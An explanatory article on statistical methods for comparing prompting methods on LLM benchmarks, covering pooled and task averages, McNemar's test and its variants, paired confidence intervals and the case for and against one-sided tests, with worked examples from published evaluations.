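# Statistical tests for comparing prompting methods on benchmark suites: McNemar's test, one-sided testing and averages that hide losses

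## What is being compared when two prompts answer the same benchmark?

A large language model, such as the models behind ChatGPT, takes a text input, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. The prompt's wording can change how often the model answers correctly, so researchers have proposed many prompting methods, which are fixed procedures for turning a question into a prompt. To find out whether a new method beats an older one, they usually run the same model on the same test questions with each method and compare the percentages of correct answers. The reported gain is typically a few percentage points. Statistical tests help researchers judge whether such a gain reflects a real difference between the methods or only chance in which questions were included in the test.

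### Prompting methods

Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, catalogued 58 text-based prompting techniques. Most of them build on a few simple ideas.

Zero-shot direct prompting asks for the answer without showing the model any worked examples, as in "Translate the word 'cheese' to French." Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. For instance, the lines "2+2: four" and "4+5: nine" come before an unfinished "8+0:" for the model to complete. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. In an example from Schulhoff and colleagues, the prompt starts with a solved problem about Jack, who has two baskets of three balls each. The solution shows the multiplication before the total, and the new question follows. A zero-shot version replaces the solved problem with the sentence "Let's think step by step."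 *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced chain-of-thought prompting, cautions that it helps some tasks more than others and predicts the largest benefit when a large model is given hard problems with several steps.

In *SELF-ICL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed having the model invent three questions resembling the test question, answer them, and use the results as its few-shot examples. They compared Self-ICL with direct prompting and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting. In their main experiment, every method ran on InstructGPT with the same settings, so only the prompting method changed.

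A benchmark score depends on the prompt, the reply and the marking rule together. An answer counts as right only if the marking procedure finds the right option in the reply, so a method that produces badly formatted replies can lose accuracy for that reason alone. When GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than InstructGPT, Chen and colleagues suspected that it did not follow the formatting instructions.

### Items, tasks and suites

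An item is one benchmark question, which the model gets right or wrong. A task is a set of items of one kind, and a benchmark suite is a collection of tasks whose results researchers report together.

Many prompting studies have used the BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) suite. In one item from its date-understanding task, today is Christmas Eve of 1937, and the model must choose the date ten days earlier from six options. According to Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the suite's creators started from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks by 450 authors. They kept 23 tasks on which no language model had outperformed the average human rater and randomly sampled up to 250 items from each, for a total of 6,511.

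Prompting studies often use a different set of tasks that also numbers 23. Two of the original tasks, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, come in versions with three, five and seven objects. Some researchers count each version as a separate task, for a total of 27, the figure in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025). Chen and colleagues started from those 27 and kept only the multiple-choice tasks. That removed object counting, word sorting, multistep arithmetic and Dyck languages (a bracket-closing task), and left 23 tasks with 5,511 items. Twenty tasks have 250 items each. The other three are causal judgement with 187, snarks (spotting the sarcastic sentence) with 178 and penguins in a table with 146.

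BBH is no longer a hard test. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) reported in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that the best models had passed 90% accuracy on BBH and that it was disappearing from reports on new models. It still matters because many published claims about prompting rely on it. Kazemi and colleagues also noted that 8 of the original 23 tasks have only two possible answers, so random guessing gets about half of their items right.

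### Two ways to average

A suite yields one accuracy per task, and a headline needs a single number. The pooled average (or micro average) is the accuracy over all items together, so larger tasks count for more. The task average (or macro average) is the mean of the task accuracies, and each task counts equally whatever its size. Take an invented suite with one task of 300 items and another of 100:

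| | Task A (300 items) | Task B (100 items) | Pooled average | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline prompt | 240 right (80%) | 40 right (40%) | 280/400 = 70.0% | 60.0% |
| New prompt | 228 right (76%) | 50 right (50%) | 278/400 = 69.5% | 63.0% |

The new prompt scores half a point lower than the old one on the pooled average but three points higher on the task average. Both figures are correct, because the pooled average measures performance on a randomly chosen item, while the task average measures performance on a randomly chosen task. Neither shows that the new prompt did worse on one task, and averages over larger suites hide losses in the same way.

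On BBH the two averages are close because most tasks are the same size. Chen and colleagues report a pooled average of 50.81% for direct prompting over all tasks (2,800 right answers out of 5,511). The task average of the same results would be 51.05%. *Lion* (2023), a paper on training small models to imitate ChatGPT, also reports an average over these 23 tasks, but its numbers match the task average. The word "average" in a results table can therefore mean either quantity.

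Other choices can change the headline score much more. Kazemi and colleagues summarised their harder successor to BBH with a harmonic mean, an average that very low scores pull down sharply. The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% by that measure, but its accuracy was 23.9%.

### Why an accuracy is only an estimate

The 250 date questions in BBH matter because they indicate how well a model would answer date questions in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The observed accuracy is an estimate of the accuracy over that whole population, which is the quantity of interest. A different draw would have given a somewhat different estimate.

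The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from draw to draw. For an accuracy p on n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model that gets half of 164 questions right, where the standard error is about 4 percentage points. At the same accuracy, it is about 3.2 points for a BBH task of 250 items and about 0.7 for all 5,511 items. A conventional 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side, so for an accuracy near 50% on a single BBH task, it extends about 6 points each way.

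Noise comes from the model's output as well as from the choice of items, because many models pick their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, notes that one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the published gap between two models. Miller's assumption also fits the items within a BBH task better than it fits the tasks themselves. The items are a random sample, at least where the original task had more than 250, but the tasks were chosen for being hard.

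### The vocabulary of hypothesis testing

A hypothesis test checks whether the observed difference is larger than noise would easily produce. It starts by assuming there is no difference, which is called the null hypothesis. For two prompts, the null hypothesis is that they would be equally accurate over the whole population of items, even if they answer some items differently.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If p = 0.03, two equally accurate prompts would show a gap at least this large in about 3 of every 100 draws of items. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) warns against misreading the p-value as the probability that the prompts are equally accurate. The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the gain, because with enough items a trivial difference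 can produce a tiny p-value.

Before looking at the results, the researcher sets a significance level, usually 0.05, and calls a difference significant if the p-value falls below it. A false positive is a significant result when no real difference exists, and the significance level is the highest false positive rate the researcher will accept. A false negative is a failure to detect a real difference.

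Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. *PolyRoute* (2026) calculates the smallest accuracy gap that a test on its 322-item benchmark can detect with 80% power. If the true gap were exactly that large, the test would miss it one time in five. A non-significant result from a test with low power is weak evidence that two prompts are equally good.

### Where two prompts agree and disagree

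Both prompts answer the same items, so an unusually hard set of items lowers both accuracies without much effect on the difference between them. Williams therefore recommends paired comparisons, which match the results item by item and so remove the variation that comes from some items being harder than others. Computing a separate standard error for each prompt's accuracy and checking whether the two intervals overlap discards the information in this pairing.

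For right-or-wrong scores, the paired results fit into a table with four cells:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New prompt right** | a | b |
| **New prompt wrong** | c | d |

Here b counts the items answered correctly only with the new prompt, and c counts those answered correctly only with the baseline. Statisticians call these items discordant pairs. Notation varies, and some papers swap the two letters. The table also works for comparing two models or two ways of testing one model. For instance, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses b and c to compare two scoring methods on the same grammar items.

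With N items in total, the new prompt's accuracy is (a + b)/N and the baseline's is (a + c)/N. Subtracting one from the other gives

accuracy difference = (a + b)/N − (a + c)/N = (b − c)/N.

The difference in accuracy between two prompts comes entirely from the discordant pairs, which are the items that only one of the prompts gets right. Items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference, because they add the same amount to each score.

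In the main Self-ICL comparison, the new method got 2,972 items right and direct prompting got 2,800. So b − c is 172, which over 5,511 items is the 3.12-point gain that Chen and colleagues report. The two accuracies determine the difference between b and c but not their individual values. A b of 300 with a c of 128 would give the same gain as a b of 1,172 with a c of 1,000.

A smaller invented case makes the difference easier to see. On 100 items, a new prompt scores 60% and the baseline 55%. The two prompts might disagree on only 7 items:

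| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New prompt right** | 54 | 6 |
| **New prompt wrong** | 1 | 39 |

Or they might disagree on 45:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New prompt right** | 35 | 25 |
| **New prompt wrong** | 20 | 20 |

Both tables give a gain of 5 points. In the first, the two prompts differ in correctness on only seven questions, and the new prompt is right on six of them. In the second, the new prompt corrects 25 of the baseline's wrong answers but gets 20 questions wrong that the baseline got right, a nearly even split. With these two accuracies, the number of disagreements could be anywhere from 5 to 85. McNemar's test, the standard test for such paired results, uses only b and c, so it can give different results for two comparisons with identical accuracies.

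*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of having a model repair its own formal descriptions of planning problems, each over 2,400 before-and-after pairs. One method fixed 104 wrong answers and broke 12 right ones, a gain of 3.8 percentage points from 116 changes. The other fixed 159 and broke 254, a loss of 4.0 points from 413 changes. The net shifts are about the same size, but the second method changed more than three times as many outcomes.

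Two models with nearly equal scores can also disagree on many questions. On the 413 questions of *Legal Research Bench* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 31.2% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 30.8%, yet they disagreed on 104 questions. Only GLM-5.2 was right on 53 of these, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash on the other 51. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists a more extreme case from the commonsense benchmark Winogrande, where a Mistral model and Llama-3-8B disagreed on 241 items but their totals differed by only one.

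## How does McNemar's test decide whether one prompt is better?

McNemar's test uses only the items that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If the prompts are equally accurate, each should be right on about half of these items, so a lopsided split is evidence that one prompt is better.

The psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced the test in 1947. According to *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), it addressed a problem with the usual formula for the uncertainty of a difference between two percentages. The formula assumes two independent samples, but before-and-after measurements on the same patients are not independent. The scores of two prompts on the same benchmark are not independent either.

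### Disagreements as coin tosses

Let P_b be the probability that only the new prompt is right on an item drawn at random from the population, and P_c the probability that only the baseline is right. The difference in accuracy is P_b − P_c, so the two prompts are equally accurate exactly when P_b = P_c.

Now take a discordant item at random. The probability that it favours the new prompt is P_b/(P_b + P_c). This is 1/2 if the prompts are equally accurate and more than 1/2 if the new prompt is better. Under the null hypothesis, each discordant pair is therefore a fair coin toss. Write n for b + c, the number of discordant pairs. Given n, the count b follows the binomial distribution with n tosses and probability 1/2:

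P(b = k) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The formula assumes that the tosses are independent, which is true if the items are drawn independently.

The exact version of McNemar's test adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven as the observed one. The sum runs from zero to the smaller of the two counts, and doubling it covers uneven splits in either direction:

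exact p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, min(b, c))] / 2ⁿ

If b and c are equal, p is 1. Without the doubling, the result is a one-sided p-value, which needs a separate justification.

In the invented comparison, the new prompt scored 60% and the baseline 55%, and their seven disagreements split 6 to 1. Seven fair coin tosses have 2⁷ = 128 equally likely sequences. Every toss favours the new prompt in one of them, and all but one do in seven others. The probability of a split at least that favourable is therefore 8/128, and doubling it for a two-sided test gives p = 0.125. In the other version of the example, 45 disagreements split 25 to 20, and the exact p-value is 0.55. Neither result is significant, but the same five-point gain is much weaker evidence in the second case.

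### The chi-squared statistic and its variants

When n is large, a normal curve approximates the binomial distribution well, and the test becomes easy to do by hand. In n fair tosses, b has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. The distance of b from its mean is (b − c)/2. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and squaring it gives McNemar's statistic:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

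Under the null hypothesis, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. A result is significant at the 0.05 level if the statistic is above 3.84, or equivalently if b and c differ by more than 1.96 × √(b + c). With 100 disagreements, the split must be at least 60 to 40.

The normal curve is smooth, whereas b and c are whole numbers. With n fixed, b − c can change only in steps of two. In 1948 Allen Edwards proposed subtracting half a step before squaring:

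corrected χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

This continuity correction brings the p-value close to the exact one.

The mid-p version starts from the exact test but counts the observed split at half its probability. For a two-sided test with b and c unequal, that means

mid-p = exact p − C(n, b)/2ⁿ

For the 6–1 split, the exact p-value of 0.125 falls to 0.070.

The guide to *mcnemar*, a function in the Python machine-learning library mlxtend, gives two examples in which one model scores 99.7% on 10,000 items and the other scores 99.6%, a difference of ten items. In the first, their disagreements split 11 to 1 and the exact p-value is 0.006. In the second, they split 25 to 15, the corrected statistic is 2.025 and p is 0.155.

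### Two comparisons on GPQA

*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) examines whether, when one model reviews another's draft answer, the draft itself helps or a stronger reviewer simply solves the question again. One of its benchmarks is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The paper uses the two-sided McNemar's test with the continuity correction and reports the discordant counts.

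The first comparison is between two models given the same prompt. GPT-5-mini answered 151 questions correctly and Gemini Flash Lite 122, a difference of 14.6 percentage points. Only GPT-5-mini was right on 45 questions, and only Gemini Flash Lite on 16. The calculation is

(|45 − 16| − 1)²/(45 + 16) = 28²/61 = 12.85

This is far above 3.84, and p is 0.0003.

The second comparison is between two prompts for the same model. GPT-5-mini received the question together with a draft answer to review. In one condition, the draft was the answer that Gemini Flash Lite had actually written. In the other, it was a placeholder in the same format with no relevant content. GPT-5-mini got 157 questions right with the real draft and 148 with the placeholder, a gain of 4.5 points. The disagreements split 16 to 7:

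(|16 − 7| − 1)²/(16 + 7) = 8²/23 = 2.78

The p-value is 0.095, so the 4.5-point gain is not significant at the 0.05 level. The gain depends on just 23 questions, and if three of them had gone the other way, the split would have been 13 to 10.

Ning and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where the real drafts lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. On 43 problems only the real draft led to a correct program, and on 76 only the placeholder did. The corrected statistic is 32²/119 = 8.61, with p = 0.003. The difference in accuracy is smaller than on GPQA, but the evidence for it is stronger because there are about five times as many disagreements. Ning and colleagues suggest that a reviewer tends to keep the structure of a flawed draft program but can easily discard a poor multiple-choice answer.

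### Which version to use

The four versions can give noticeably different p-values for the same counts. The first row below is an example from *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013). Of 161 cancer patients, 16 had a complete response only after an additional treatment and 6 only before it.

| Split | Uncorrected χ² | Corrected χ² | Exact | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
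| 16–6 (patients) | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.035 |
| 16–7 (two prompts, GPQA) | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.064 |
| 45–16 (two models, GPQA) | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0002 |

The choice of version of the test determines whether the result for the patients is significant. No version gives a p-value below 0.05 for the two prompts, although the uncorrected and mid-p versions come fairly close.

The traditional advice is to use the exact test for small counts and the chi-squared statistic for large ones. The mlxtend guide, for example, recommends the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. The exact test's false positive rate never exceeds the chosen level, but it is often far below that level because whole-number counts allow only certain p-values. This strictness makes the test miss real differences. With 23 disagreements, a 16–7 split gives an exact p of 0.093 and a 17–6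 split gives 0.035. No split falls in between, so testing at the 5% level in practice means testing at 3.5%. With five disagreements or fewer, even a unanimous split can't reach significance.

Fagerland and colleagues measured the size of this effect. They calculated false positive rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, accuracy and association between the paired outcomes, with 10 to 100 pairs each. They enumerated every possible outcome instead of relying on random simulation. At a nominal 5% level, the results were as follows:

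| Version | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Share of cases above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected χ² | 4.3% | 5.37% | 29% |
| Corrected χ² | 1.9% | 3.57% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.67% | 0% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 0% |

They recommend the mid-p version in any situation, and the uncorrected statistic for researchers who can accept slightly exceeding the nominal level fairly often. They advise against the exact and corrected versions, which need larger samples. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the uncorrected and mid-p versions needed 42 and 43 pairs on average, compared with 49 for the exact test and 50 for the corrected statistic.

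Mid-p's false positive rate never exceeded 5% in the wide range of cases that Fagerland and colleagues examined, but there is no formal guarantee that it never will. A researcher who must guarantee a maximum false positive rate therefore still has a reason to prefer the exact test. Kübler and colleagues chose it for that kind of purpose, to detect whether a change meant to make a model cheaper to run had reduced its accuracy.

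Later simulations on data resembling AI evaluations support the 2013 advice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested methods for evaluations with 15 to 100 items and recommends mid-p for right-or-wrong scores. The choice matters less for larger benchmarks. In simulations with 500 items, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found false positive rates within about one percentage point of 5% for all four versions. In cases designed to give 80% power, the exact and corrected versions had a median power of 76%, compared with 79% for the other two.

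Borderline results can still occur with large samples. The same paper compares Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on 10,042 commonsense questions from the HellaSwag benchmark. Their scores differed by 0.46 points, with p = 0.049 by the uncorrected statistic and 0.054 by the exact test. These p-values represent practically the same strength of evidence, even though they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A researcher should still choose a version of the test before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to report whichever gives the smaller p-value.

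Fagerland and colleagues advise against the correction, but mlxtend applies it by default, Williams presents the corrected form in his review, and Ning and colleagues used it. The correction makes the tests in *Revision or Re-Solving?* conservative, so the significant results would remain significant without it, but some of the non-significant ones are closer to the threshold than they appear.

### What happens to the items on which the prompts agree?

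Items that both prompts get right or both get wrong add equally to both scores, so they don't affect the p-value. If one prompt alone is right on 16 items and the other alone is right on 7, the continuity-corrected statistic gives p = 0.095 whether the benchmark has 198 items or 10,000.

Their number does affect the size of the gain in percentage points. On 198 items, a lead of nine correct answers is 4.5 percentage points, but on 10,000 it would be 0.09. The accuracy difference is the product of two quantities:

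(b − c)/N = [(b + c)/N] × [(b − c)/(b + c)]

The first factor is the share of items on which the prompts disagree, which is 11.6% in the GPQA comparison of two prompts. The second is how lopsided those disagreements are, which is 39% in the same comparison. McNemar's test depends on the lopsidedness and the number of disagreements, but not on their share of the benchmark. So if two prompts rarely disagree, one can be significantly better and still make almost no difference to overall accuracy.

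Kübler and colleagues used this property to save computing time. They ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times, with some randomness in its answers, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions on academic subjects. They then removed the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, reasoning that a small change to the model was unlikely to affect them. The remaining 6,807 questions contained 2,116 of the 2,472 outcomes that changed when they compressed the model, so the shorter test kept most of the evidence for detecting a loss of accuracy. It could not measure the size of that loss on the full benchmark, because removing the stable questions inflates the percentage difference.

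One exact test does use the items on which the two prompts agree. It covers every possible table with N pairs instead of treating the number of disagreements as fixed. Fagerland and colleagues found that it performed about as well as mid-p but was much harder to compute.

### A confidence interval for the gain

Researchers should report a confidence interval for the accuracy difference alongside the p-value. To derive one, give each item a difference score D: +1 if only the new prompt is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 if they agree. The average of D is the accuracy difference, (b − c)/N. The variance of D in the population is P_b + P_c − (P_b − P_c)². Replacing the probabilities with the observed proportions gives the standard error of the difference:

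SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/N] / N

Statisticians call the resulting 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, a Wald interval.

For the two prompts on GPQA, the standard error is √(23 − 81/198)/198, or 2.4 percentage points, and the interval runs from −0.2 to 9.3 points. The data are therefore compatible with both no gain and a gain of nine points, so p = 0.095 does not prove that the drafts made no difference. For the two models, the interval runs from 7.2 to 22.1 points. GPT-5-mini is almost certainly better than Gemini Flash Lite on such questions, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

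The Wald interval tends to be too narrow when there are few items. When b = c = 0, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. In 2012, Bonett and Price proposed adding one to both b and c and two to N before applying the same formula. For the two prompts on GPQA, the adjusted interval is −0.4 to 9.4 points, almost the same as before. Arawjo recommends the adjusted interval for paired right-or-wrong scores on small test sets, where it performed better than the alternatives in simulations.

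### How much precision does pairing add?

McNemar's test could seem wasteful, since it discards most of the items. In fact the paired analysis is usually far more precise than a comparison of two separate accuracies. Let A and B be the scores of the two prompts on a random item, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two prompts tend to succeed on the same items, as they usually do when some items are harder than others. Treating the two scores as independent leaves out the last term and so overstates the uncertainty.

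Kübler and colleagues work through a typical case in which both accuracies are 50% and the two sets of answers differ in correctness on 10% of items. Each score has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the sum is 0.50. But A − B is zero on 90% of items and either +1 or −1 on the rest. Since its mean is zero, its variance is 0.10, so the covariance must be 0.20. Ignoring the covariance makes the variance five times too large and the standard error about 2.2 times too large. On 1,000 items, the correct standard error is 1.0 percentage point, and the unpaired formula gives 2.2. A gain of three points would be three standard errors from zero with the correct standard error, but well short of significance with the unpaired one.

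Pairing can change the conclusion on real data too. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B on 25,282 items from six benchmarks before and after storing some of its intermediate results at lower numerical precision. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, as the model lost 1,241 correct answers and gained 1,042. The paired standard error is 0.19 points, so the drop is more than four standard errors from zero. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives a standard error of 0.44 points, so the drop is only 1.8 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

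How much pairing helps depends on how often the prompts disagree. In the invented comparison of 60% with 55% on 100 items, the unpaired standard error is 7.0 points. The paired standard error is 2.6 points with 7 disagreements and 6.7 with 45. If the two prompts succeeded on unrelated sets of items, the covariance would be zero and pairing would add nothing. Readers can't work out the number of disagreements from the two accuracies, so they can't do the correct test if a paper publishes only those. Publishing b and c, as Ning and colleagues did, adds two numbers per comparison.

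### From classifiers to prompting methods

Machine-learning researchers used McNemar's test long before they compared prompts. Williams credits much of the framework to a 1998 paper by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, which distinguished between questions that researchers often confuse. Comparing two classifiers, which are finished programs that assign labels to inputs, is different from comparing two learning algorithms, which produce classifiers from training data. An algorithm can seem better than another just because the training data happened to suit it. The question may also concern one task or many.

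Dietterich was mainly concerned with false positives when comparing learning algorithms on small datasets. He recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that researchers can run only once. For algorithms they can run ten times, he recommended splitting the data in half at random, training on each half and testing on the other, and repeating this five times. Unlike a single run, this procedure can measure how results vary with the training data.

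A finished prompt combined with a particular model resembles a classifier, and McNemar's test is suited to comparing two such combinations. A prompting method is more like a learning algorithm. Few-shot prompting, for instance, produces different prompts depending on which solved examples the researcher selects. If a researcher picks one set of examples and runs the benchmark once, the p-value applies only to that set and doesn't measure how much the result would change with another set, different instruction wording or another model.

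McNemar's test remains valid when a model's replies are random, as long as chance affects each item separately, because the extra disagreements fall on both sides. Kübler and colleagues ran the unmodified Llama model twice with identical settings. They had turned off random word choice, but small rounding errors still changed the outcome on 331 of 25,282 items, or 1.3%. The model lost 163 correct answers and gained 168, a nearly even split that is not significant under McNemar's test.

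One run can't show how many disagreements come from the prompts and how many would have occurred anyway. Ning and colleagues used the providers' default settings and did not fix the random seed. They also happened to run GPT-5-mini twice with the same direct prompt. It scored 151 and 153 out of 198 on GPQA, but 644 and 627 out of 1,054 on LiveCodeBench, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce this noise.

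The coin-toss argument also fails if items are not independent. Questions on the same subject, or built from the same template, may all favour the same prompt, so 20 disagreements contain less evidence than 20 separate tosses. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* measured this effect among the ten best models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, grouping the items into 14 subjects. For the typical pair of neighbouring models, the variance of the difference was 1.9 times what independent items would give. For one pair the ratio was 31.5, because one model's advantage was concentrated in certain subjects.

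### Scores that are not simply right or wrong

Some benchmarks give partial credit. A summary might get a score from 1 to 5, or one from 0 to 1 for its overlap with a reference text. The counts b and c don't fully describe these results, because a large improvement on an item would count the same as a tiny one. The analysis can still start from D, the new prompt's score minus the baseline's on each item. With many items, a paired t-test compares the average of D with its standard error. Two other methods use resampling.

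The paired bootstrap simulates drawing a new benchmark. The computer draws N items at random from the original N, with replacement, so some items appear several times and others not at all. Each item keeps its scores from both prompts, which preserves the pairing. The computer then averages D over the new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages forms a confidence interval, and the difference is significant if the interval excludes zero.

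The permutation test instead simulates the null hypothesis that the prompts are interchangeable. Under that hypothesis, swapping their scores on any item would make no systematic difference. A swap reverses the sign of D, so the computer reverses the sign for each item with probability 1/2, then calculates the new average. It repeats this m times. If k of the new averages are at least as far from zero as the observed average, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1).

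For right-or-wrong scores, the permutation test is equivalent to the exact McNemar test. When two prompts agree on an item, their score difference D is 0, so changing its sign has no effect. For each discordant item, D becomes +1 or −1 with equal probability. In a simulated example, Kübler and colleagues obtained p = 0.2201 from the exact test and 0.2192 from random permutations.

Converting graded scores to right or wrong can discard a lot of information. Kübler and colleagues compared the original Llama model with a heavily compressed version on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They scored each reply by its overlap with correct reference answers. Compression lowered the average score from 59.2% to 55.3%. When they counted scores above 0.5 as right and the rest as wrong, McNemar's test gave p = 0.042. A test that used only which version scored higher on each question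 gave p = 0.023. The permutation test on the full scores gave p = 0.00001, the smallest value possible with the number of permutations they used. All three tests were one-sided.

For repeated runs, Kübler and colleagues average each item's results over the runs and apply the same permutation test to the averages. Treating every run as a new set of items would be a serious mistake. If ten runs all gave the same 16–7 split, adding them up would give a 160–70 split and a tiny p-value, even though the researcher had still tested only 198 questions.

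In Arawjo's simulations, the bootstrap's intervals for paired right-or-wrong scores were too narrow even with 100 items, and he advises against using it for smaller sets. With 500 items, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found that its false positive rate was within a percentage point of 5%. The permutation test works with few items, but its null hypothesis requires gains and losses of the same size to be equally likely, not just equal average scores. A prompt that slightly improves many answers and makes a few much worse could have the same average as the baseline and still violate that assumption, which can distort the p-value when there are few items.

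## When is a one-sided test justified?

Most of the tests described so far are two-sided, so a lopsided split counts as evidence whichever prompt it favours. A one-sided test can detect a difference in only one direction, which the researcher must choose before seeing the results. For a new prompting method, that direction is usually improvement, so the null hypothesis is P_b ≤ P_c (the new prompt is no better than the baseline) and the alternative is P_b > P_c.

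### Half the p-value

The exact one-sided p-value is the probability that n fair coin tosses favour the new prompt at least b times:

one-sided exact p = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Fair coin tosses are equally likely to be lopsided in either direction, so when b is larger than c, the one-sided p-value is exactly half the two-sided one. The 23 disagreements between two prompts on GPQA split 16–7, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.047 and a two-sided p-value of 0.093. The difference between the prompts is significant at the 0.05 level only under the one-sided test.

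If the split had been 7–16 against the new prompt, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.983. An 11–12 split would have given 0.66. Neither result is significant on the one-sided test, although the first is fairly strong evidence of harm and the second is close to a tie.

A one-sided test accepts a slightly less lopsided split as significant. These are the smallest splits that reach the 0.05 level with the exact test:

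| Disagreements | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5–0 | none |
| 23 | 16–7 | 17–6 |
| 100 | 59–41 | 61–39 |
| 1,000 | 527–473 | 532–468 |

A one-sided test needs about 21% fewer items than a two-sided test to reach 80% power, because the number required is roughly proportional to (1.645 + 0.84)² for a one-sided test and (1.96 + 0.84)² for a two-sided one. Lakens (2016), in *TL;DR*, puts the gain in efficiency at about 20%.

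### Is a prediction enough?

Defenders of one-sided tests say they are justified when the researcher has predicted the direction and claims only that the new method is better, or when a result in the opposite direction would not change any decision. *On the use of one‐sided statistical tests in biomedical research* accepts either reason and warns that two-sided tests would produce too many false negatives in such cases.

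In a 1994 *BMJ* note, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Null hypothesis*, the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman wrote that "expectation of a difference in a particular direction is not adequate justification" for a one-sided test. They considered such a test generally appropriate when the researcher would respond to a large effect in the other direction exactly as to no effect.

This disagreement matters for prompting research because almost everyone who proposes a new method expects it to help. If that expectation were enough to justify a one-sided test, nearly every paper on a new prompt could use one. Bland and Altman's criterion depends on what happens after the test. A one-sided test fits, for example, if a company will switch to a new prompt that is better but keep its current one whether the new one is equally good or much worse. OnlineStatBook's *One- and Two-Tailed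 Tests* gives a similar example of a cold treatment, which would be worthless whether it was worse than a placebo or no better.

A one-sided test is harder to justify in a published comparison. Ruxton and Neuhäuser, in *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?* (2010), ask researchers to explain in the published paper why they are more interested in one direction, and why they would treat a large difference in the unexpected direction the same as a non-significant difference in the expected one.

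If a new prompt wins 20 disagreements with the baseline and loses 80, a researcher who planned a one-sided test can report only that the prompt gave no significant improvement. Most researchers would instead investigate what went wrong and warn readers, who would want to know. Under Ruxton and Neuhäuser's criterion, those researchers should have planned a two-sided test.

A one-sided test can be justified when only harm would change the decision. *One sided and two sided hypothesis tests* describes a trial that compared miscarriage rates after a human papillomavirus vaccine and after a control vaccine. The investigators used a one-sided test because a lower rate after the human papillomavirus vaccine would not have been a safety concern. Kübler and colleagues give a similar reason for testing only whether a compressed model has become less accurate.

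### Late choices and looser thresholds

Readers usually can't check when a researcher chose the direction of a test. *The Search for Significance*, a study of published p-values in psychology, points out that researchers might therefore use a one-sided test when only that test gives a significant result. UCLA's *What are the differences between one-tailed and two-tailed tests?* calls it inappropriate to switch to a one-sided test after a two-sided test has failed to reach significance, however close the result was.

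Choosing the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the data raises the false positive rate. Suppose two prompts are equally accurate and a researcher always tests in whichever direction the data point, at the 0.05 level. The false positive rate is 5% in each direction, or 10% in total. A researcher who starts with a two-sided test, and runs a one-sided test in the predicted direction only if the first result is not significant, has a rate of about 7.5%. The two-sided test contributes 2.5% in each direction, and the switch adds another 2.5% in the predicted one. Lakens recommends registering the analysis plan in advance, partly because it can convince reviewers that the researcher intended a one-sided test from the start.

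A one-sided test makes statistical significance easier to reach, even when researchers choose it before seeing the results. For a gain in the predicted direction, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level is equivalent to a two-sided test at the 0.10 level. A reader who sees "p < 0.05" in two papers may wrongly assume that both results met the same standard when one paper used a one-sided test and the other a two-sided test.

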